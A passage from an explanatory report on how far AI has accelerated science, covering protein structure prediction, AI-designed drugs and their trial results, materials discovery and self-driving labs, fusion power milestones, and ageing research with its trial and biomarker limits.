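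The effect on later research is smaller and harder to measure. Google DeepMind (2025) cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies innovation policy, in which researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. Yet Hill and Stein found that the total rate of experimental work had hardly changed. These findings could both be true if the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold were already more productive, or if they took a larger share of the time available on the same instruments.

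AlphaFold 2's measured effect on medicine also depends on what it is compared with. Google DeepMind notes that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite work connected with AlphaFold 2 as typical work in structural biology. But Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research as "moderate and mixed", because other leading advances in structural biology often did about as well. Five years may be too short to see the benefits, and knowing a protein's shape helps with only a small part of developing a drug.

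Other parts of biology have nothing like the Protein Data Bank, the archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, the laboratory work behind AlphaFold's training data cost about $17 billion. The data were also unusually consistent, because most proteins in the archive have one main shape, different laboratories measuring it get nearly the same answer, and journals require authors to deposit their results in a standard format. A cell's response to a drug has no single right answer because it depends on the type of cell, its age, what it has been fed and how the laboratory handled it.

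In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) blame disappointing results in medicine mostly on cell data that are too sparse or, more often, too messy. They quote the biotech journalist Derek Lowe, who writes that "we don't know how to clean this stuff up" and doubts that anyone can. According to DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒* (2026), Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who runs a drug company, thinks the next generation of drug discovery needs 1,000 times more data. If she is right, the next advance comparable to AlphaFold will require a great many experiments first, though robots could run some of them.

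### Rentosertib, from target to trial

Rentosertib is the most complete test of AI-designed medicine so far, because researchers used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow the decline.

Insilico Medicine's software combined measurements from scarred tissue with published papers and patents, and ranked the proteins that might drive the scarring. It identified TNIK, an enzyme that drug developers had largely ignored when treating such scarring. A second program generated molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made the best candidates and tested them in cells and animals. The company went from searching for a target to having a molecule ready for safety studies in about 18 months. A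 year later it had finished the first tests in people, as AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes one of these tests, which involved 78 healthy volunteers.

Xu, Ren and colleagues published the first trial in patients, a Phase 2a trial, in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was getting which. The researchers mainly wanted to check safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

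| Group | Patients | Patients with serious adverse events | Average change in lung capacity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 3 | −20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 7 | +98.4 ml (10.9 to 185.9) |

The difference between the two groups is about 119 ml, more than the roughly 80 ml that doctors consider noticeable to a patient. But the groups were tiny, and combining their intervals gives a margin of error of about 130 ml, so the true benefit could be anything from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The higher number of serious adverse events on the drug could also be due to chance. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The result is encouraging enough to justify a larger trial, but it doesn't establish that the drug works.

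The larger Phase III trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reports that the trial involves 47 centres in China and will measure the yearly loss of lung capacity. If the company divides the patients equally between drug and placebo, and their results vary as much as in the earlier trial, the margin of error will fall to about 43 ml. That should be small enough to confirm a benefit of the size seen so far.

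Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, about three years after the first patients entered Phase 2a. That is twice as long as the search for the drug, which took about 18 months. If recruitment takes another year, the last patient will finish in about September 2028. Even if AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, that date would be at most 18 months earlier.

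### How AI-designed drugs fare in trials

As of August 2026, no country had approved a drug that AI designed from start to finish, according to 科创板日报's *AI制药，新痛点* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 46 new drugs in 2026 by 9 October, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026*. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last checked on 18 November, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval.

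The first approval of an AI-discovered drug could come within months. The FDA expects to decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). After 16 weeks, 35% of patients taking it had completely clear skin, compared with 14% of those taking a rival pill that works the same way. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

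Zasocitinib blocks the enzyme TYK2, which the rival pill already targeted. Its designers knew that blocking TYK2 helps patients and needed a molecule that blocked it better. Approval would show that computers can help design an excellent molecule, but it would be much weaker evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease, which is the harder problem that rentosertib tests.

Results by trial phase follow the same division. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe and at what dose, which depends heavily on the molecule's chemistry. Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and so of whether its target matters. Jayatunga and colleagues published an early count in 2024. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives newer figures for small companies over three years. The table's figures for all drugs come from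 the FDA, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI.

| Phase | All drugs that move on | AI drugs in Jayatunga and colleagues | AI drugs in Roland |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | about 70% | 21 of 24 | 75% |
| II | about 33% | 4 of 10 | about the same as similar companies' other drugs |
| III | 25–30% | none yet | too few to analyse |

Roland calls the 75% a substantial advantage over comparable companies that don't use AI, whose drugs fail more often than the FDA's average suggests. The Phase II sample is so small, with four successes in ten, that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

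Better results in Phase I alone can't transform medicine. A drug entering trials has about a 6% chance of passing all three phases, based on multiplying the FDA's success rates for each phase. If every drug passed Phase I, that chance would rise to only 9%. Doubling the Phase II success rate would raise it from 6% to about 13%, but AI has not yet done that.

Individual drugs have also had mixed results. In 2020, newspapers hailed DSP-1181 as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. It took about a year to design instead of four or five, but its developers dropped it in 2022. PharmaVoice reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS got no further than Phase I, and that Recursion, another leading AI drug company, cut back its programmes after two disappointments. Recursion has done better with a drug it licensed from Takeda after AI suggested a new use for it. In patients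 who develop hundreds of precancerous growths in the bowel, the drug reduced the growths by a median of 43% in three months.

The best late-stage result involves a different use of AI. Moderna and Merck make a personalised cancer treatment for which an algorithm chooses targets from the mutations in each patient's tumour. They have announced that a Phase III trial of the treatment combined with Merck's existing drug Keytruda met its goals for survival without the cancer returning. Primack and Rychlewski point out that AI is used here to make decisions about individual patients rather than to discover drugs. No team of people could make those decisions by hand for thousands of patients at a reasonable price.

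Roland reports that the total time to develop a drug grew in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade, because companies took longer to recruit patients and left longer gaps between trials. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork, but not with the laborious work of setting up a trial at hundreds of sites.

### Millions of crystals, few new materials

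AI might be expected to progress faster in materials science than in medicine, because materials research doesn't need to recruit patients. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. GNoME's neural network estimated the energy of candidate crystals, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checked the promising ones, and the network then trained on the results. The share of its choices that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80%. About 380,000 of the crystals remained stable when compared with all the others.

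Researchers can calculate that a crystal is stable without knowing how to make it or what to use it for. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined Google DeepMind's predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were small variations on known compounds. More than 18,000 contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which would rule them out for nearly any product. Google DeepMind could reply that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, so the network was often right about which crystals can exist. Its list is best understood as a set of candidates to investigate.

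A companion paper seemed to show that robots could make such materials quickly. At the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software wrote recipes based on published research, and robotic arms mixed powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays. When a recipe failed, the software generated another. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that in 17 days the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds, all supposedly new.

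Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metal atoms share the same positions at random. The prediction had assumed that each metal had its own position, and the automated analysis could not reliably tell the two arrangements apart. The A-Lab's leaders conceded that a person could have analysed the samples better, but maintained that the point had been to show a laboratory working by itself. The lab did show this, as its robots mixed and heated materials for weeks without help, but the mistake came in identifying what they had made.

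People still quote figures from a study of AI in materials science that is worthless as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in late 2024, claimed that an AI tool helped 1,018 scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. For a few months this seemed to be excellent evidence that AI helped ordinary materials scientists, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

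### What self-driving laboratories have shown

Later self-driving laboratories have had clearer successes, mostly in improving a single quantity that an instrument can measure. In 2025 a team at MIT described CRESt, a system that reads scientific papers, proposes mixtures of metals and directs robots to make and test them. In three months it explored more than 900 mixtures and ran 3,500 tests to find a catalyst for one type of fuel cell. The best catalyst contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. People still did most of the work of finding out why some results were inconsistent.

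A group at North Carolina State University sped up measurement in experiments where robots make tiny semiconductor crystals by pumping chemicals through a thin channel. Until 2025, the robots held each recipe steady, waited for the reaction to finish and took one reading. The group then had them change the recipe continuously and take a reading every half-second, which produced at least ten times as much data in the same time. People came up with this method, but it is the kind of improvement optimists expect from AI.

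In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a laboratory in finding cheaper ways to make a protein in a test tube, using machinery extracted from cells. Over six rounds GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and Ginkgo's robots tested them, while people prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. The cost fell 40%, from the previous best of $698 a gram to $422. The work covered only one easily measured protein, and the same mixture may not work well for others.

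Robots can help develop drugs too. 科创板日报 describes an unattended laboratory in Suzhou, China, owned by the company MegaRobo. In four months it completed 56 rounds of design and testing on antibodies against 18 targets, which the company equates with three to four years' work by 40 or 50 researchers, roughly a tenfold gain in time. But that is only about three rounds per target. If the laboratory worked on all the targets at once, each round took more than five weeks. Most of the gain apparently came from working in parallel, and a project that needed 20 such rounds in sequence would still take about two years.

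### AI's hypotheses at the bench

In the laboratories described so far, people chose the goal and AI searched for the best way to reach it. Proposing an explanation or a treatment is closer to what scientists regard as discovery. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that generate, criticise and rank hypotheses, provided an example in 2025. Biologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. After two days, its top suggestion was that the pieces borrow tails from different viruses. The biologists had already reached the same conclusion after about a decade of work, but had not yet published it. However, one of their earlier papers, which the system could use, contained an important part of the answer. The two days also did not include the experiments needed to show which of the system's suggestions was right.

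In a second test, the same system suggested three kinds of drug to treat liver scarring, and researchers at Stanford University tried them on small clumps of human liver tissue. Two of the three worked, but neither of the two drugs picked by the lead scientist did. FutureHouse's system Robin proposed treating a common cause of blindness by helping cells in the retina clear away debris. People tested its suggestions, Robin analysed the results and proposed more, and the best was ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. The project, including the paper, took about two and a half months. Ripasudil has not yet been shown to work in patients with the disease.

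Success rates vary a good deal with the difficulty of the task:

| What AI proposed | Tested | Worked in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for liver scarring (Stanford, 2025) | 3 | 2 |
| New antibiotic molecules (MIT, 2025) | 24 | 7 |
| Complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria (Arc Institute and Stanford, 2025) | about 300 | 16 |

Even the lowest rate, about 5%, is impressive, since a virus's genome has thousands of letters and a few wrong ones can make it useless. For antibiotics, the usual method of testing large collections of chemicals finds something promising well under 1% of the time. But in one part of the antibiotic project, chemical suppliers could produce only two of about 80 designs. One of those two killed drug-resistant gonorrhoea and worked in mice.

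These rates all come from early tests. A drug that works on liver tissue in a dish is about as far along as rentosertib got in its first 18 months. The new enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found in September 2026 is at an even earlier stage because its function is unknown.

### Which steps became faster

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a protein's shape | months or years | minutes or hours, where the prediction is good enough | thousandfold or more |
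| Antibody work on 18 targets | 3–4 years | 4 months | about tenfold |
| Finding a drug candidate | 2.5–4 years | 12–18 months | two- to threefold |
| Clinical trials and the gaps between them | about ten years | about ten years | none so far |

The times for drug candidates are averages that Insilico Medicine gives for its own projects, in which chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules. The ten years for trials comes from Bloomberg's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026). On these figures, a typical new drug would take a little over 11 years instead of a little over 13, which is about 1.2 times as fast.

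## Fusion power and slower ageing

Scientists can name most of the steps that remain before fusion power stations and drugs that slow ageing become practical. AI might save years on the steps that involve prediction and design. Better reasoning does much less to speed up the others, which involve welding steel, bombarding it with neutrons, or following patients until enough of them fall ill or die.

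### Why a gain above one is not a power plant

Most fusion projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which join to make helium and a fast neutron. The products weigh slightly less than the ingredients, and the missing mass becomes energy. The nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles.

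Physicists measure success by energy gain, written *Q*, which is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy put in. Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California has pushed *Q* above one. It fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can, filling it with X-rays that crush a two-millimetre capsule of fuel. NIF first exceeded a gain of one in December 2022 and had done so eight times by late May 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that NIF set its record on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser light released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13.

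The 8.6 megajoules would bring about 25 litres of cold water to the boil. The gain counts only the laser light that reaches the target as input. The 2022 shot used 300 to 400 megajoules of electricity to produce 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy (Kritcher, 2023, *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*), a return of about 1%. A laser power plant would also have to repeat the shot several times a second, with a fresh target each time.

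A rough formula shows what a plant needs:

electricity produced ÷ electricity used for heating = *h* × *g* × (*Q* + 1)

Here *h* is the share of electricity that the heating system delivers to the fuel, and *g* is the share of heat that the generators turn back into electricity. If both are 40%, the plant breaks even at a *Q* of about 5. At a *Q* of 10 it uses 57% of its output for heating, and at 25 it uses 24%. With lasers as inefficient as NIF's, a plant would need a *Q* above 400 to break even. The formula ignores pumps, magnets and cooling, so a real plant needs a somewhat higher *Q*.

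### SPARC, ITER and Helion in late 2026

The main alternative to lasers is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the plasma away from the walls. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that grew out of MIT, is finishing one called SPARC in Massachusetts. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that CFS has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all investment in the fusion industry, and expects SPARC to produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the company's own account, said in August that SPARC would start "in coming months". SPARC will begin with low-power pulses and work up to a *Q* above one. The design aims for more than ten, so SPARC could fall well short of its target and still exceed one.

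SPARC's advantage is its stronger magnets. For plasmas of the same shape and quality, fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's magnets can reach 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 for ITER, the much larger international tokamak in southern France. Each cubic metre of SPARC's plasma could therefore yield up to 28 times as much power. CFS plans to follow SPARC with ARC, a plant in Virginia that would supply about 400 megawatts of electricity from the early 2030s.

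ITER's timetable is slower. On 25 and 26 November 2026, a crew of more than 100 lowered the seventh of its nine sections into place. The load weighed about 1,400 tonnes and had less than five centimetres of clearance on each side at the tightest points (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). After the last two sections go in next spring, twelve robots have to weld all nine into one vessel without warping it (Hochwarth, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*, 2026). ITER (2024) plans to begin research in 2034 and to use deuterium and tritium from 2039. It aims for a *Q* of at least ten but will not generate electricity.

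Helion, which Sam Altman has backed, made the most ambitious promise when it said its first plant, Orion, would supply Microsoft with electricity in 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that on its website Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year, and an executive has said that full power won't come before 2029 or 2030. Helion has also changed the goal for its prototype, Polaris, from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more electricity than it produced.

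Two plasma physicists raised deeper doubts in papers this year. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner doubted that the fuel nuclei could stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy before the fuel cools, and more efficiently than older estimates suggest. Helion publishes less than its competitors, so outsiders can't easily judge its claims. CFS's dates look more credible, although ARC still depends on a machine that nobody had switched on by August.

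### What AI does for fusion

AI has already proved useful in controlling plasma. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) trained a neural network on a simulated tokamak, then used it to control a real one. It adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second and held the plasma in shapes that had previously required separate, carefully tuned controllers. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, which gave the computer time to steer the plasma away from it. If uncontrolled, such an instability can end a pulse and damage the machine.

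AI also helps design fusion targets. In Livermore's MADA tool, a language model takes a hand-drawn sketch of a fuel capsule and a request in plain English, writes the input for a physics simulation and launches thousands of runs on a supercomputer. In a recent demonstration it produced a new target design. Making a new target is slower. If the design changes the metal can around the capsule, engineers may need several months to specify and manufacture it.

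Better theory can also reduce the need for experiments. Physicists have known since 1982 that a tokamak plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once it gets enough heating power, but they could not reliably calculate how much power it needs. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, reports that an EPFL team now has a model that can. Engineers could use it to choose a new reactor's heating system before they build the reactor. Optimists expect AI scientists to do large amounts of this kind of theoretical work.

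The history of laser fusion shows the risk of trusting calculation too far. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that John Nuckolls, who proposed the method in the 1960s, predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough, but it took two million. Nuckolls had a pencil and one-dimensional simulations. Today's models are vastly better, but they improved partly because experiments with a series of ever larger lasers revealed their errors.

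Tokamak designers will soon face a similar gap in the data. Helium nuclei carry a fifth of the energy from each reaction and stay in the plasma, so at a *Q* of ten they supply two-thirds of its heat. No tokamak has run under those conditions. AI can help researchers prepare for many possible outcomes, but they will have to run SPARC to find out which one occurs.

### Neutrons, tritium and construction

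The neutron carries the other four-fifths of the energy out of the plasma and into the wall. Neutrons knock atoms in the steel out of position and can create pockets of helium that make it brittle. Over the life of a wall, they may displace every atom dozens of times. Materials scientists can simulate single collisions well, but whether a component cracks depends on the combined effect of billions of collisions under heat and stress.

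Ordinary nuclear reactors are an imperfect test of materials for fusion because their neutrons have less energy than fusion neutrons. Spain is building a dedicated neutron source, IFMIF-DONES, which should open in the 2030s. Even then, samples will need time to accumulate damage. If a source displaces each atom ten times a year, a sample needs five years to reach 50 displacements per atom, and only a more powerful source could shorten this.

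Tritium supply is another problem. Tritium decays with a half-life of 12.3 years, so almost none exists in nature, and the world's civilian stock is roughly 25 to 30 kilograms, mostly from Canadian-style fission reactors. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms a year, so it would use up that stock in about six months. Every plant must therefore make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Some neutrons escape or hit something else, so designers add materials such as beryllium or lead that release extra neutrons.

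Nobody has yet run a complete tritium-breeding system on a fusion reactor. A contract for one is among five on offer for the United Kingdom's planned fusion plant, STEP, according to nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026). AI could find a better arrangement of lithium and pipes, but engineers can't measure how much tritium they recover until they have a strong, steady supply of fusion neutrons.

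A recent delay in ordinary nuclear power suggests that AI could help speed up construction. Canada's first small modular reactor, at Darlington in Ontario, will miss its October 2030 target, and its owner blames the delay on unfinished engineering work for a new design. Joule Post's *BWXT Finishes C$80 Million Cambridge Expansion as Darlington SMR Slips Past 2030* (2026) notes that the factory supplying the reactor was ready. Finishing drawings, checking them against one another and writing safety documents are largely thinking work. If AI could do that work in weeks, the first fusion plants might avoid one of the most common causes of delay.

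| Step towards fusion power | What AI could shorten | What people must build or wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A *Q* well above ten in a tokamak | Choosing settings, controlling the plasma | Finishing SPARC and raising its power pulse by pulse |
| Walls that survive neutrons | Proposing alloys, planning tests | A neutron source, then years of exposure |
| Breeding tritium | Designing the lithium blanket | Trying it on a working fusion machine |
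| A first power plant | Engineering drawings, safety documents, scheduling | Magnets, welding, concrete and commissioning |
| A reliable, affordable plant | Diagnosing faults, planning repairs | Several years of operation |

Companies don't have to complete these steps one at a time. CFS is designing ARC while it assembles SPARC, and a first plant could run with walls that engineers replace often. Such shortcuts could produce fusion electricity in the early 2030s, but at an unknown cost. The European Union seems to expect a longer wait. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026) reports that the EU wants rules and finance in place by 2034 so that companies can build its first commercial plants.

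### Treating, slowing and reversing ageing

People often confuse three medical goals when they talk about longer life. Treating a disease removes one cause of death. Slowing ageing would make the risk of nearly every disease rise more slowly with age. Reversing ageing would return an old person's body, and therefore their risks, to an earlier state.

Curing one disease, slowing ageing and reversing ageing would have very different effects. A complete cure for cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, since other diseases would remain. In adults, the chance of dying within a year doubles about every eight years. If a 70-year-old's risk is 2%, a drug that slowed ageing by a fifth would stretch the doubling time to ten years, so the risk would reach 4% at 80 instead of 78. A treatment that reversed ageing by eight years would immediately cut the 70-year-old's risk to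 1%.

### Partial cellular reprogramming

The best-funded approach to reversing ageing builds on a 2006 discovery by Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi, who turned adult mouse cells into something like embryonic stem cells by switching on four genes. The cells lose many signs of age, but they also lose their identity as skin or nerve cells, and they can form tumours in a living animal. In partial reprogramming, researchers try to stop the process partway by switching the genes on only briefly or by leaving out the most dangerous of the four, a cancer gene called *c-Myc*.

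In 2016 a team at the Salk Institute in California did this in mice with a disease that mimics rapid ageing. The team turned the genes on for two days a week, and the mice lived about 30% longer. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used three of the genes to restore some vision in old mice and in mice with damaged optic nerves. The company Rejuvenate Bio later gave the same three genes to normal mice at 124 weeks old, near the end of their lives. Treated mice typically lived another 18.5 weeks, compared with just under nine for the others. This doubled their remaining life, as news reports said, but lengthened their whole life by only about 7%.

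Human testing is at its earliest stage. In January 2026 the FDA cleared Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, to test the three genes in people with glaucoma or a type of optic nerve stroke. Doctors inject a virus carrying the genes into the eye. The genes work only while the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, so stopping the pills should switch them off. The trial is small and mainly tests safety. The eye is suitable because doctors can measure vision precisely and little of the virus spreads elsewhere.

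Success would show that partial reprogramming can be safe in one human tissue and perhaps repair it, but not that anyone will live longer, because a whole-body treatment would have to reach the brain, heart and other organs at the right dose for each without causing a tumour in any of them. Tumours can take years to appear, and the FDA advises companies to follow people who receive this type of gene therapy for up to five years.

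AI has helped with the earliest step. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in which Altman has invested $180 million, announced that a specialised language model had redesigned two of the proteins that Yamanaka's genes encode. In a dish, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of some reprogramming markers as the natural ones. That could make the method faster, but fuller reprogramming is also what makes it dangerous, so the finding doesn't lead directly to a safer treatment.

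### Why proof takes so long

If healthy-looking 70-year-olds took a pill that slowed ageing by a fifth, after five years their risk of dying would be only about 8% lower than that of people on a placebo, because the benefit builds up gradually. Assuming the death rates above and the usual statistical standards, a five-year trial would need about 130,000 people to detect the effect, while a ten-year trial would need about 13,000.

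Reversing ageing would be much easier to prove than slowing it. A treatment that took eight years off someone's biological age would immediately halve their risk of death, and a trial of 2,000 people could confirm that in about two years. The objection that lifespan trials must take decades therefore applies more to drugs with modest effects. If AI finds a drug with a large effect, researchers should be able to tell fairly quickly that it saves lives, though not how long the people who take it will live.

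Researchers could save time by counting several diseases as well as deaths. The planned TAME trial would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and record heart disease, cancer, dementia and death over about six years. The trial had not started ten years after its designers proposed it, mostly for lack of money, since no company profits from an old drug that anyone can make. Trials in dogs give quicker but less certain answers. The company Loyal has enrolled about 1,300 dogs in a trial of a daily pill meant to extend healthy life.

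A reliable biomarker, a measurement that changes early and predicts the final result, would save the most time. The main candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical tags on DNA. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock uses 353 DNA sites and typically comes within about four years of a person's true age. But its accuracy in estimating age doesn't show that a drug which lowers the reading also delays death.

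Existing clocks give conflicting results. In a trial called CALERIE, about 220 adults either tried to cut their calories by a quarter for two years or ate as usual. On one clock, the dieters aged 2 to 3% more slowly, while other well-known clocks showed no significant change. Reprogramming makes the problem worse because it directly rewrites the tags that the clocks measure. A younger reading might mean that the body is younger, or only that the tags have changed.

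A drug can improve a biomarker and still increase deaths. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers later tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients given a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 given the placebo.

AI's best chance to speed up ageing research is probably to search for better biomarkers in medical records and stored blood from past decades, because researchers can already find out how long the people lived. But researchers don't yet have a treatment that slows human ageing, and they need at least one, preferably several, to validate a biomarker by checking whether changes in it match changes in death rates.

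| Step towards slower or reversed ageing | What AI could shorten | What people must do or wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right genes, proteins or drugs | Most of the search | Tests in cells and animals |
| Reaching every organ | Designing viruses or other carriers | Checking where they go in animals and people |
| Ruling out tumours | Predicting risky doses | Up to five years of follow-up |
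| A valid biomarker | Finding candidates in old data | Trials that compare it with illness and death |
| Showing that people live longer | Choosing participants, analysing results | About two years for a large reversal, ten for a modest slowing |

### Longevity escape velocity

Some advocates think people alive today need only survive until the first good treatments to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which average remaining life expectancy rises by more than a year each year. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who popularised the idea, argues that treatments needn't be perfect, because if the first ones give a 60-year-old another 20 years, researchers have 20 years to develop the next. In 2021 he put the chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036 at 50%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the most health-conscious people to reach it around 2030, largely because of AI.

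De Grey's argument depends on how long each round of treatments takes to develop and test. If a round takes 15 years and adds ten years of life, patients fall behind by five years each time. If AI cut the 15 years to eight, they would gain two years instead. Later rounds may also be harder to test, since they would have to repair kinds of damage that appear only in people older than anyone has yet been.

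The demographer S. Jay Olshansky thinks nothing in the data comes close to the idea. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, he and his colleagues studied the countries with the longest-lived populations and found that life expectancy rose by an average of only six and a half years between 1990 and 2019, and that the rise was slowing. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would live to 100 in this century.

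The eight-year doubling rule explains why gains are so slow. Lowering death rates by 2% a year, a good historical pace, adds about 0.23 years to life expectancy each year, very close to what Olshansky found. Adding a full year each year would require death rates at all ages to fall by 8.3% a year, halving every eight years. Even demographers who dispute that progress is slowing, such as the late James Vaupel, expected life expectancy to rise by about 2.5 years a decade, a quarter of escape velocity.

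The same rule is evidence against Amodei's suggestion that a lifespan of 150 would continue the twentieth-century trend. Life expectancy nearly doubled in that century mainly because far fewer children died, and rich countries can't repeat that. If death rates fell by 2% a year for another century, life expectancy would rise by about 23 years, to a little over 100. If that gain came within a decade, it would exceed escape velocity for that decade, but life expectancy would still be far below 150.

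Olshansky's paper makes an explicit exception for treatments that markedly slow ageing, and he has campaigned for research into them. He and de Grey disagree mainly about whether such treatments are close. Past death rates show that ordinary medicine won't produce escape velocity, but not what a future drug that slows ageing would do. De Grey's case is harder to make because it requires a series of such treatments, and nobody has yet demonstrated one in people.

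### What to look for by 2035

None of the three views includes dated forecasts for both goals, but each implies some. The predictions below assume that AI reaches human parity by about 2030.

| View | Fusion in 2035 | Ageing in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| A century of progress in a decade | Several plants selling electricity, with better designs under construction | A treatment that clearly slows or reverses ageing in people |
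| Experiments and institutions set the pace | SPARC has passed a *Q* of one, but any first plant is late or unreliable | Treatments for a few diseases, no valid biomarker and no proof of longer life |
| Fast in some fields, slow in others | One or two early plants at most, because building remains slow | Strong human evidence, at least for some organs, after a flood of discoveries |

A *Q* above one in SPARC won't distinguish the three views, because all of them allow it and people designed the machine before AI could do much research. A better test for fusion is a plant that, over a full year, supplies more electricity than it uses and breeds its own tritium. For ageing, a better test is a randomised trial in which healthy older people on a treatment die at a much lower rate from several unrelated causes. A trial of a true reversal could start as late as 2032 and still produce results in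 time.

If both the fusion plant and the ageing trial succeed by the end of 2035, the optimists will have been right about physical work as well as thought. If only the trial succeeds, the result would favour Amodei's view, and if neither does, it would favour the sceptics. If only the plant succeeds, the result would fit none of these views well and would suggest that money and good magnets had mattered more than AI. But if AI reaches human parity only in the mid-2030s, two failures would be weak evidence against the optimists, because their decade of rapid progress would have barely begun.

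## Space elevators, nanorobots and mind uploading

Known physics appears to allow space elevators, molecular factories and uploaded minds, but nobody has a complete plan for achieving any of them. Fusion engineers can list most of their remaining work, whereas each of these three goals also needs at least one new discovery. How much AI can help depends on the kind of problem each discovery involves. A search problem has many candidates and a quick way to check each one. A measurement problem needs data that only instruments can supply. In a construction problem, people know what to make but can't yet make it at the size or quality they need.

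### A cable that has to hold itself up

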